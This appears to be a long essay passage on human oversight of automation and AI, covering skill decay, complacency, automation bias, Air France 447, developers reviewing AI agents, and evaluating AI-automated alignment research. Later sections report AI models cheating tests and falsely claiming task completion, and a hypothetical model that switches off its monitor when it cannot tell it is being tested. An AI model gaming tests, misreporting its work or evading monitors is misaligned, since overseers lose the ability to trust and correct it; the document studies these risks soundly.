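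*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) addressed part of this problem. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, grouped by rank (captain or first officer) and fleet (long-haul or short-haul). Fleet was the strongest predictor of performance, with long-haul pilots flying less precisely. If age or seniority were the main cause, rank should have been the strongest predictor. Recent practice predicted performance much better than total experience or time since flight school. The two fleets could still have differed in other ways, and again nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier.

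These results conflict less with those of Casner and colleagues than they first appear to. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle had swung to the end of its scale, which misses a good deal of clumsy flying. Their pilots were also volunteers, who tend to be more skilled than a random sample. Pilots did worse in another test, Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments alone and performed below the standard an airline licence requires. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, these pilots had rated themselves higher than they flew, which suggests that pilots may misjudge whether they could take over.

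### Whether doctors lost skill after AI arrived

Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can now mark suspected adenomas on the video as the doctor works. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied specialists in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies and who began to use this software on some days but not others. Lenharo reports that in the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it.

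This is a fall of about a fifth, and both figures describe doctors working unaided. It is the nearest thing to direct evidence that AI erodes expert skill. But the study was observational, meaning that the researchers recorded what happened in ordinary practice and did not assign doctors or patients to conditions at random. The detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor:

detection rate = share of patients with an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one

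Suppose that 40% of patients had an adenoma in the first period and that doctors found one in 71% of them, for a detection rate of 28.4%. The rate would fall to 22.4% if doctors found one in only 56% of the patients who had them. It would fall by the same amount if doctors still found one in 71% of those patients but only about 32% of all patients had an adenoma, which could happen if the patients on days without AI were younger or at lower risk. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have recorded.

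Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, make this criticism and add that the doctors may have changed how hard they tried. The study itself seems to suggest something similar, saying that continuous exposure to such tools can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without AI. A doctor in that state still has the skill but is not using it fully.

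The speed of the change also makes lost skill a doubtful explanation. These doctors had long experience and kept doing colonoscopies throughout, some without AI. Nothing in the research on skill decay suggests that such people would lose a fifth of their ability in three months. A habit of waiting for the software to mark the screen could form that quickly. However, the skill of spotting faint shapes on a moving image might fade unusually fast.

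Yuichi Mori, who co-authored the study, told Lenharo that more research is needed to confirm the effect. A better study would randomly assign the software to some doctors and test all of them on the same recorded videos, in which the number of adenomas is known. Researchers could also take the software away again and see how quickly detection recovered. If it recovered within a day or two, the doctors had probably been making less effort, whereas a recovery that took weeks of practice would probably mean they had lost skill. The cause makes no difference to a patient whose doctor has no AI that day, but retraining would help only if the doctor had lost skill.

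### Learning to spot faults by doing the work

The doctors and pilots already had skills they could lose, but someone who joins after automation may never acquire them. This might not matter if the job is only to monitor, since people can perhaps learn that by doing it.

In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) tested this with 18 people and a moving target on a screen. Some participants tracked the target themselves, while others watched an automatic system do it. From time to time the controls began to behave differently, and the participants had to notice. Kessel and Wickens described an earlier experiment of the same kind in *The Internal Model*. In that experiment, the "order" of the controls changed, so pushing a stick might set the cursor's speed at one moment and, without warning, its acceleration the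 next.

People who were controlling the system detected changes faster and more accurately than people who were watching it. Kessel and Wickens then had participants swap roles. Those who had controlled the system first were better at detecting changes when they later monitored it with their hands off the controls, which suggests that the advantage didn't come only from feeling the changes through their hands. Participants who had monitored first did not benefit from it when they moved to controlling. When monitoring, participants with manual experience also relied on different visual cues from those without it, so doing the task seems to have taught them what to look for.

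If this holds generally, it strengthens Bainbridge's worry about plants that depend on skills their monitors acquired in an earlier manual job. The newcomer at the tank would be worse than the veteran both at taking over and at noticing that he needed to, however many hours he had spent watching. But 18 people and a simple display are weak support for a general claim. Other experiments from the period disagreed about whether people detect failures better while controlling or while watching. A review by MITRE, an American research organisation, describes earlier studies that seemed to favour automatic control. However, those studies concern what people notice at the time, whereas the finding about swapped roles concerns what they learned beforehand.

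### When AI help teaches and when it does not

A programmer who asks an AI system for code is in a similar position to the participants who watched. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial to see what such programmers learn. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each engineer had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and produce the correct answer on request, and the other worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

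The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill people need to check AI-written code. In its account of the trial, Anthropic, where the research took place, plausibly attributes this to the group without AI running into more errors and having to fix them alone. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience, according to ITPro's *‘Not a shortcut to competence’*.

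Some people learned well with AI, depending on how they used it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| What participants did with the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
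| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no AI, and they took slightly less time. The most striking score, 86%, comes from only two people. Shen and Tamkin assigned the AI at random but let participants choose how to use it, so the people who asked good questions may have been those who would have learned the most anyway. The trial shows that access to AI reduced what people learned on average, but not that telling them to ask for explanations would fix this.

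The trial also measured learning over about half an hour, with a test immediately afterwards. Participants failed to form a new skill, or formed it less well, but none lost a skill they already had, although commentators often cite the trial as evidence that AI makes programmers lose their skills. It did not test whether participants would have caught up after a month of using Trio at work.

Other studies of learners found similar harm. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. An unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without AI, students who had used it scored 17% worse than those who never had. A version designed to guide students without giving them the answer raised practice scores by 127%, but neither harmed exam scores nor clearly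 improved them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which participants took tests without AI before and after a practice session where they could ask for AI help. Participants again chose whether to ask, and those who did scored worse on the final test. They asked more often when help was cheap.

There is also substantial evidence on the other side. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. The agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and new and less skilled agents gained most. When the system went down, agents who had used it kept some of their gains. The less experienced ones seem to have picked up ways of communicating from stronger colleagues. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites similar evidence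 for beginners, from a study of 69 children and teenagers in which an AI code generator did not damage what they learned about programming.

The outages were not a planned experiment, and the study covered one kind of work at one company. Resolving issues quickly is also a different skill from recognising a bad suggestion. But the result is hard to dismiss, and it shows that AI help does not always prevent learning.

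Tsipursky suggests that the difference depends on what people have to do with the help. A support agent reads the suggestion, decides whether to change it, sends it, sees how the customer reacts and then handles the next case. On this view, the agents were still doing the job, with a good example in front of them, while a student who copies a solution does none of the work. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the six patterns in the programming trial and what Kessel and Wickens found.

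People's motives probably also matter. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use in a person's practice record were associated with slower improvement, but this was not the case among those who had made the rosters of two elite contests. This is probably because the contests forbid AI, which selects for people who use it to practise more effectively rather than to avoid practice. If so, a study of only the best performers would make AI look harmless to skill because it would exclude the people AI harmed.

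### How sure the evidence makes us

People almost certainly get worse at tasks they stop doing, and become less accurate. There is also good reason to think that the mental skills in a job fade faster than the manual ones. Arthur et al., Wang et al., Mengelkoch et al. and Casner et al. all found this, using quite different methods.

How fast a skill fades is much less certain. A reasonable guess is that someone who has recently learned a physical procedure loses half of the gain in accuracy after six or seven months of not using it at all. But the length of disuse explained only about 14% of the variation in Tatel's accuracy results, so the loss in any particular job could be far larger or smaller. The average may also understate the loss, because people begin to relearn a task as soon as the second test starts, and some will have practised in between without telling anyone.

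There is no trustworthy estimate of how fast experts lose skill when they monitor a machine that does their old job. The pilot studies compare different people or test them only once, and the colonoscopy study lasted six months and cannot separate changes in skill from changes in effort. Gan and Gan leave each organisation to measure the share of skill its people keep from one period to the next, by testing them without the tool and retesting them later.

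The evidence that newcomers learn less when a machine does the work for them comes from better-designed studies, several of which assigned AI use at random. But these studies cover only minutes or weeks, while a career lasts decades. Never acquiring a skill could also be a more serious problem than losing one, because veterans can relearn what they have forgotten, and they are the people who would have taught the newcomers.

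## Losing track of the process and ceasing to check it

Someone can keep every skill a job requires and still fail at a takeover. Suppose a skilled researcher who trains language models every day is asked by her manager to rescue a colleague's project, where research agents have been training a model for a week and its scores have just collapsed. She has never seen the project, so she doesn't know that the agents changed the training data two days ago, or which of the odd-looking settings are deliberate. Now suppose the colleague takes over instead. He has followed every step the agents took and knows exactly when the scores began to fall, but he hasn't trained a model himself for three years and no longer remembers how to track down this kind of bug.

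She lacks situation awareness. A day or two of reading and asking questions could fix that, but a refresher course would not. His skills have decayed, so he needs practice rather than a better summary.

In real cases, losing track of a process is harder to tell apart from ceasing to check it, because keeping track is partly a skill, and the pilots Casner and colleagues tested seem to have partly lost it. A pilot who doesn't know where the aircraft is may have been distracted for ten minutes, or may have lost the habit of checking. Only the distracted pilot will recover as soon as somebody points to the map.

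### Four failures that leave skill intact

Loss of situation awareness is one of four failures that can affect a fully skilled person. The heated tank can illustrate all four. Suppose again that scale has built up on the heating coil and the temperature has started to fall.

- **Lapse of vigilance:** the operator has been watching the display for an hour, and her attention has drifted, so she doesn't notice the fall.
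- **Loss of situation awareness:** she sees the fall but doesn't know that the steam valve is already fully open, so she can't tell why it is happening or what will happen next.
- **Complacency:** she hasn't looked at the display since lunch, because the controller has always worked. Complacency means checking a reliable machine less than its possible failures warrant.
- **Automation bias:** the control system reports a faulty sensor, and she believes it, although a second thermometer also shows the fall. The term covers following a machine's wrong advice and also missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

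Researchers often describe all these people as "out of the loop", meaning that they have not been running the process and so respond slowly or wrongly when it fails. The phrase does not identify the cause. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, list lost skill, poor vigilance, complacency and changed feedback to operators among the possible causes.

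### Watching without seeing, and seeing without understanding

The classic experiment on vigilance dates from the Second World War, when Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. Norman Mackworth, on whose work Bainbridge based her half-hour limit, had people watch a blank clock face for two hours as a pointer moved one step every second. Occasionally, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key. People missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. When they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, they did not get worse.

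These results are milder than Bainbridge's limit suggests. After two hours, Mackworth's watchers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals. That miss rate would be alarming in a plant where one missed signal could cause an explosion, but most of the decline came early and rest prevented it. Vigilance also matters less when the signal remains visible. A double jump is gone in a second, but a reviewer who loses concentration over a research paper can reread the page.

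Endsley and Kiris studied what happens once a person knows that the machine has failed. Their participants did a navigation task with an expert system, an early kind of AI program that applies rules taken from specialists. Some made the decisions themselves with its advice, while others left more of the decisions to it. The system then failed, and everyone had to continue without it. Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide. Those who had left everything to the system could still report the basic facts of the situation but understood less of what the facts meant.

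Endsley and Kiris concluded that participants most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from working out answers to receiving them. Skill decay is an unlikely explanation, because a laboratory session is too short for people to lose much skill. How much control participants kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost, and this finding led to research on partial automation, such as Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999).

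### Why people check reliable machines less

A complacent operator can check and understand the display but doesn't look at it often enough. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). In two experiments, 40 people worked on a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The system missed some faults, which the participants had to catch.

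For some participants, the system's reliability stayed the same. For others, the system switched every ten minutes between catching 56% of the faults and 88%. People with the steady system caught about a third of the faults it missed, while people with the changeable one caught about 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. But when participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the missed faults with either system.

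This last result suggests that boredom was not the cause. Participants missed faults when they had other work to do, probably because they gave their attention to tasks that seemed to need it more. That can be a sensible choice. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that missing a fault doesn't prove complacency, since someone who checks exactly as often as they should will sometimes be looking elsewhere. To call a person complacent, we need some standard for how much checking the machine warrants. A rough one is that a check is worth making when

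chance of a fault × chance that the check finds it × cost of missing it > cost of the check

Suppose one in 100 of an agent's software changes contains a serious fault, and a careful half-hour review finds four out of five such faults. If a missed fault takes 20 hours to repair, each review saves about ten minutes on average, which is less time than the review takes. Skipping the review is complacent if the repair takes 200 hours, because each review then saves more than an hour and a half.

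People rarely know how often a machine fails, and a run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A machine that fails once in 100 tasks has a 60% chance of completing its first 50 without a failure, and by then its user may have stopped checking it.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. An operator who misses a fault because no alarm sounded may be showing both. They found complacency in experts as well as novices when several tasks competed for their attention, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected experts and occurred in teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions prevented it. An organisation therefore can't solve these problems by hiring experienced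 people and telling them to be careful.

The failures also develop and reverse at very different speeds. These figures are rough, and they come from different kinds of work:

| Failure | How quickly it develops | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse of vigilance | Within about half an hour of continuous watching | A rest of similar length |
| Loss of situation awareness | Within seconds or minutes of losing track of a fast process | Catching up, which takes 15 to 30 minutes in a plant and perhaps days on a research project |
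| Complacency | After about 20 minutes in the laboratory | Seeing the machine fail, though perhaps only briefly |
| Automation bias | Possibly with the first piece of bad advice | Consulting independent evidence |
| Skill decay | Over weeks or months without practice | Practice, usually for less time than the original learning took |

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's civil aviation safety investigators, the BEA, supports a more complicated explanation than the one people often give, which is that automation had left the crew unable to fly once the autopilot switched itself off.

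The captain left the cockpit for a rest at about 2:02 UTC, as the aircraft approached a belt of tropical storms. The two co-pilots left in charge were alert. One warned the cabin crew to expect turbulence, and at about 2:08 they adjusted the weather radar and turned 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid a storm. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, most likely because ice crystals had blocked the tubes used to measure airspeed. The pilot flying immediately said that he had the controls. Both men noticed the disconnection, though it startled them, so a lapse of vigilance explains little of what followed.

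The pilot flying then pulled the nose up. Over the next minute or so the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and lost speed. BEA calls his movements abrupt and excessive, and attributes them partly to surprise. According to a simulation, if he had done nothing, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but hardly changed height. His apparent lack of flying skill may not have been the result of decay, because neither co-pilot had ever trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where a pilot has to move the controls gently.

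Both co-pilots saw within seconds that the speed readings were wrong, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, and they soon lost track of what the aircraft was doing. Its computers displayed messages about the consequences of the fault, but none that named the fault itself. The second co-pilot was reading these messages aloud while the aircraft climbed. When he noticed the climb, he told his colleague several times to go down, but his colleague did not lower the nose enough. This differs from the loss of awareness that Endsley and Kiris studied, because the co-pilots seem to have understood the situation reasonably well while the autopilot was on and to have lost track of it after they took over, when they had too much to deal with.

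At 2:10:51 a stall warning began, and a synthetic voice repeated the word "stall" for 54 seconds. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning, and the pilot flying kept raising the nose.

Automation bias may be part of the reason. The flight director, a display that shows a pilot which way to move the controls, had disappeared and come back several times. When the stall warning started, the display was showing that the pilot should raise the nose, and BEA thinks it probably influenced him. This is an inference from the recorded data, since nobody knows what he was looking at. But excessive trust in automation can't explain why the crew disregarded the stall warning, which was accurate. Two very short stall warnings just after the autopilot disconnected may have led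 them to doubt this longer one.

There is less evidence of complacency. The aircraft's computers normally prevent a stall, but they had turned off this protection when the speed readings disagreed. BEA suggests that the pilot flying may not have fully realised this and may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. If so, he was relying on the protection without checking that it was still on.

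The captain came back at 2:11:42. His position was much like that of the researcher whose manager calls her in on a Saturday, except that he had less than three minutes. He had almost 11,000 flying hours, but he had missed the 90 seconds that would have explained what he saw. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the co-pilots could tell him only that they had lost control and had tried everything. The stall warning had just stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the readings the warning depended on. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to bring the danger back. BEA thinks it was almost certainly too late to save the aircraft by then.

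BEA studied 13 other incidents in which similar Airbus aircraft lost reliable speed readings while cruising, as flight 447 had. The autopilot disconnected every time. BEA found no sign that any of the crews had applied the official procedure, and four crews did not correctly identify the problem. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe flying limits, so the autopilot disconnecting can't by itself explain why flight 447 crashed.

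Automation still contributed, because pilots get little practice at flying by hand at high altitude when the autopilot normally does it, and because the flight director and the stall warning both behaved misleadingly. But these problems need different solutions. Better training might have prevented the climb, but the captain still would not have known what had happened while he was away, and a pilot with perfect manual skills would still have had to decide which display to believe.

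### Developers who supervise AI agents

Software developers who use AI agents have a job closer to the reviewer's, since they mostly judge finished work and can take their time. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the 17 used agents every day. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the group is not a cross-section of the profession.

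These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, and then reviewed the result. When they noticed trouble during a run, it was often through indirect signs, such as the agent taking unusually long. Not watching can be reasonable, because someone who can inspect the finished code has less need to watch the agent write it. But some of them no longer understood their own software well. Because the agent had written the code, one developer had to spend a lot of time understanding it before making a change as small as adjusting a font size.

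Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used when reviewing an agent's work. Developers assumed the agent had followed the agreed plan, treated code that passed its tests as correct, and skimmed the work because they believed serious problems would stand out. They also trusted the agent on subjects they knew little about. This last shortcut is the most worrying because these were the subjects where they were least able to spot a mistake. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go."

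Dhanorkar and colleagues interpret this trust as a sign of automation bias. It could also simply reflect a lack of knowledge. A pilot who follows one faulty altimeter can check the others, but a developer who doesn't know Go has little to compare the agent's code with.

They also argue that the shortcuts are necessary adaptations to the volume of work, not signs of laziness. The shortcuts are reasonable for some tasks. Developers let agents work almost unsupervised on prototypes, where a fault would do little harm, while one who worked on a larger system read and approved every line. But the interviews can't show whether developers generally checked as much as each task required, because nobody counted the faults they missed. The tasks were also small, and agents now take on much longer ones.

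### How checking changes over repeated tasks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, counted missed faults. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom described how checking stops: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In an experiment, 36 other people then completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, failed the automatic tests because of a visible fault on another, and passed them despite a silent fault on the remaining one. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent before handing the code over.

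They fixed 10 of 36 silent faults in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix one, they still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The warning about the tests was not enough, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about instructions.

Participants fixed more faults in the second round, which is not what we would expect if people simply became more complacent with use. But Dissanayake and colleagues showed them their results between the rounds, so many learned that code they had accepted was wrong. Practice at the tasks may also have helped. Participants went beyond the compulsory tests about 91% of the time in both rounds, but their checks in the second round were more likely to lead them to the fault.

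In one task, the agent's program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might have missed it.

About two-thirds of the failures involved people who relied on the compulsory tests alone or added only general checks of this sort. They may have been complacent, or they may not have known what else to test. In most of the other cases, participants checked something relevant but looked for the wrong problem, misread the evidence, or recognised the fault and failed to fix it. More effort might not have helped them. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI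 agents made no measurable difference.

A single success may be enough to bring back complacency after people see the agent fail. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. However, those 11 results came from six people, and the tasks varied so much in difficulty that the share of participants who fixed the silent fault ranged from 8% to 75%. Overall, participants were no better at fixing silent faults after a visible failure than before one. Dissanayake and colleagues describe the evidence that a visible failure has a short-lived effect as suggestive. They did not test longer runs of success, which a reviewer would experience if most of the research agents' work was sound.

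## Checking work that is better than one's own

A reviewer who has kept all her skills, knows the project well and checks every result carefully can still approve bad work if judging it takes more ability than she has. Bainbridge saw this problem in plants where a computer made better decisions than the operator who had to check them. The problem would have existed on the first day after automation, before anyone's skills had time to decline.

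### Two gaps between the reviewer and the machine

A reviewer may fall short because she has got worse or because the machine has got better. If one scale could measure both her ability and the ability it takes to judge the agents' work, her shortfall would be

shortfall = (her past ability − her present ability) + (ability the work demands − her past ability)

Say she could once judge work at level 60, and years of only reviewing have brought her down to 50. If the agents' work requires 55, she is 5 points short, and practice would more than make up the difference. If the work requires 90 two generations of agents later, she is 40 points short. Practice can win back the 10 points she lost, but she would still be 30 short even at her old level.

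She might improve beyond her old best, but people improve slowly and each new model may be more capable than the last. Chess programs have been stronger than every human player for about twenty years, and the best players haven't caught up by practising every day. When a grandmaster and a strong program disagree about a move, the grandmaster is usually wrong.

### When checking is easier than doing

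Checking work can take far less ability than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is correct. Bainbridge's argument fails for work like this because the answer is easy to test, no matter how clever the method used to find it.

A claim that something is absent is much harder to check than a claim that it is present. One crash proves that a program has a bug, but a thousand successful runs don't prove that it has none. To rule out bugs, the reviewer would have to think of everything that could go wrong, which may be as hard as writing the program. The most important claims in AI safety, such as the claim that a model is not scheming, are claims that something is absent.

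Many research problems have an answer that is right or wrong but no quick way to test it. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a set of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems. A typical one takes a world expert about a day, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, for less than $3 per problem on average. The people who set the problems could score it because they already knew the answers. A reviewer who didn't know them might have to spend days solving each problem herself, and if her answer differed, she would then have to decide which one to trust.

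Suppose an agent gets 980 of 1,000 such problems right and the reviewer, working alone, gets 800. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on a little over 200 problems, and the agent will be right on 196 of them. If the reviewer overruled the agent every time they disagreed, the number of correct answers would fall from 980 to 800. Bainbridge had this situation in mind when she asked whose decision should count.

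But the reviewer's work would still be useful. On average, she correctly answers 16 of the 20 problems that the agent gets wrong, so a third opinion on the disputed problems could correct most of the agent's errors. A reviewer with worse judgement than the agent can help to check it, as long as she makes different mistakes. If she tends to make the same ones, fewer of the agent's errors show up as disagreements.

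### Proofs that a computer can check

Another option, in mathematics, is to have a computer check the proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, a group that promotes this kind of checking.

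Proof code is a proof written in a programming language such as Lean. A small program accepts each step only if it follows from earlier steps by the rules of logic. If a plus sign should have been a minus, the next step will normally fail. The program doesn't get tired, and it checks a proof the same way even if no living mathematician could have found it.

A person still has to check that the code states the right theorem. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, which can't be negative, so a formula with subtraction may not mean what a mathematician would assume. But the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, and understanding it takes far less ability than proving it. A proof without such code is harder to check because a reader has to follow the whole argument.

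### What a proof checker cannot settle

Alignment research contains few theorems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a clear measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what it predicts. He includes mathematics in normal science because its methods of checking are strong. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, experiments and proofs can't settle much, and people have to rely on thinking about the question.

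A single alignment project can involve all three. Suppose an agent retrains a model to be less sycophantic, and the model's score on a benchmark rises from 60% to 85%. A program can confirm the score. A scientific question is whether the model has become less sycophantic or has only learned what the benchmark's questions look like, and a reviewer can investigate this by testing the model on different questions. Another question is whether the same training would work on a much more capable model, which might have reasons to hide its goals. That question is partly conceptual because nobody has such a model to test.

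frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, proposes giving agents as much number-go-up safety work as possible, including work that people don't trust them to do unsupervised. Examples are making models resist jailbreaks and "auditing games", where one team hides a flaw in a model and another has to find it. People would still choose which measurements matter and judge whether a technique will keep working on smarter models. This division of labour makes sense, but it leaves people with the work that is hardest to check.

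### Why reviewers may miss an agent's errors

Bowkis and colleagues think that the staged plan for automating alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. They are concerned about hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A task can lack clear criteria without being hard to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a picture of a bus, although it is difficult to write down exactly what makes it one.

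According to Bowkis and colleagues, judging what an alignment experiment implies is harder because researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster and see whether it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to the real case. If that judgement is flawed, agents trained on it will learn the flaws.

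Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in agents' research may be harder to find.

Optimisation pressure matters most. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that people notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers can spot 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the agent's work is much better, but reviewers can't spot any of the mistakes that remain. This also undermines the hope that a weaker reviewer can help by making different mistakes from the agent, because training has selected for mistakes that the reviewer shares or can't see.

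Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. An experienced reviewer knows where colleagues tend to go wrong and looks there first, but an agent's mistakes may be elsewhere. These mistakes can be easy to correct once someone has noticed them.

A more ordinary problem is that agents can produce more papers than people have time to read, so reviewers may rush. A larger body of evidence also contains more hidden connections between results.

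These connections matter because agents' research is likely to be more correlated than that of separate human teams. Copies of one model share their training and may all make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer starts out thinking that the model is as likely to be scheming as not. A harmless model is certain to pass the test in each paper, while a scheming one has a one-in-three chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming is about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming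 is then about 1 in 11.

A reviewer could check all ten of these papers, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still miss an error in how somebody combined them.

The last reason is that a solution for very capable AI may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all, perhaps because the arguments use concepts that no person has. Of the five reasons, only this one requires the agents to be better than the reviewer, so a developer can't avoid the other four by keeping its research agents at a human level.

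These arguments are about what could happen. Bowkis and colleagues have little direct evidence that reviewers miss more errors in agents' research than in people's, but they cite signs that agents misreport their work. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished the task in 29% of samples. Both models have since been superseded. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change as agents take on tasks that are harder to verify.

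### A file name that gives the test away

Their example of a mistake people would be unlikely to make is an agent naming a test of scheming "scheming_test.py". It shows how little may look wrong with the research.

Suppose the agent wants to know whether a model would switch off the software that monitors it. The agent gives the model a routine coding job in a folder of files, leaves the monitor where the model can switch it off, and saves the test file in the same folder. In all 200 runs, the model lists the files before it starts work, sees the test file's name, and leaves the monitor alone, so the agent reports that it found no scheming.

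The reviewer reads the report. The design is sensible, the code has no bugs and the arithmetic is right. She reruns the experiment and gets the same result, because the file still has the same name. She finds the problem only if she asks how the model might have detected the test. She could then look through the transcripts for where the model listed the files, rename the file to something dull and run the test again. If the model now switches off the monitor in 12 of 200 runs, the original result meant very little.

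She is able to do all of this, and the test takes minutes to repair. But she needs the habit of asking that question about results that look fine. Once someone finds the mistake, an automatic check can search all future tests for revealing file names, but it won't find a different kind of clue.

The example is weaker evidence of an alien mistake than it looks, since human programmers often name test files after what they test. Bowkis and colleagues mention a less obvious version. Models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the style of a test written by an AI system may reveal that it is a test. A reviewer can rename a file, but even with long practice she may be unable to see the clue in the style. She could still detect its effect by asking people to write some of the tests and comparing the results.

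### How far ordinary science is a guide

Carlsmith is more optimistic about experiments like this one. He argues that much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, so agents could do a great deal of it under human evaluation. He expects conceptual alignment research to be harder to evaluate, because fields like philosophy have a much weaker record of agreement and progress. But he thinks agents' empirical work could help here too, by testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate everything else.

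Carlsmith suggests evaluating the process that produced a piece of research as well as the research itself. If a reviewer can't tell whether an agent's conclusion is right, she can test the agent on questions with known answers and study whether its good performance carries over to harder ones. People can also use AI tools to help them evaluate, which is part of "scalable oversight". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines this as the problem of correctly rewarding what AI systems do even when people can't judge it efficiently. Carlsmith is unsure how far such help can go, and finds it hard to imagine that it would let average crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory.

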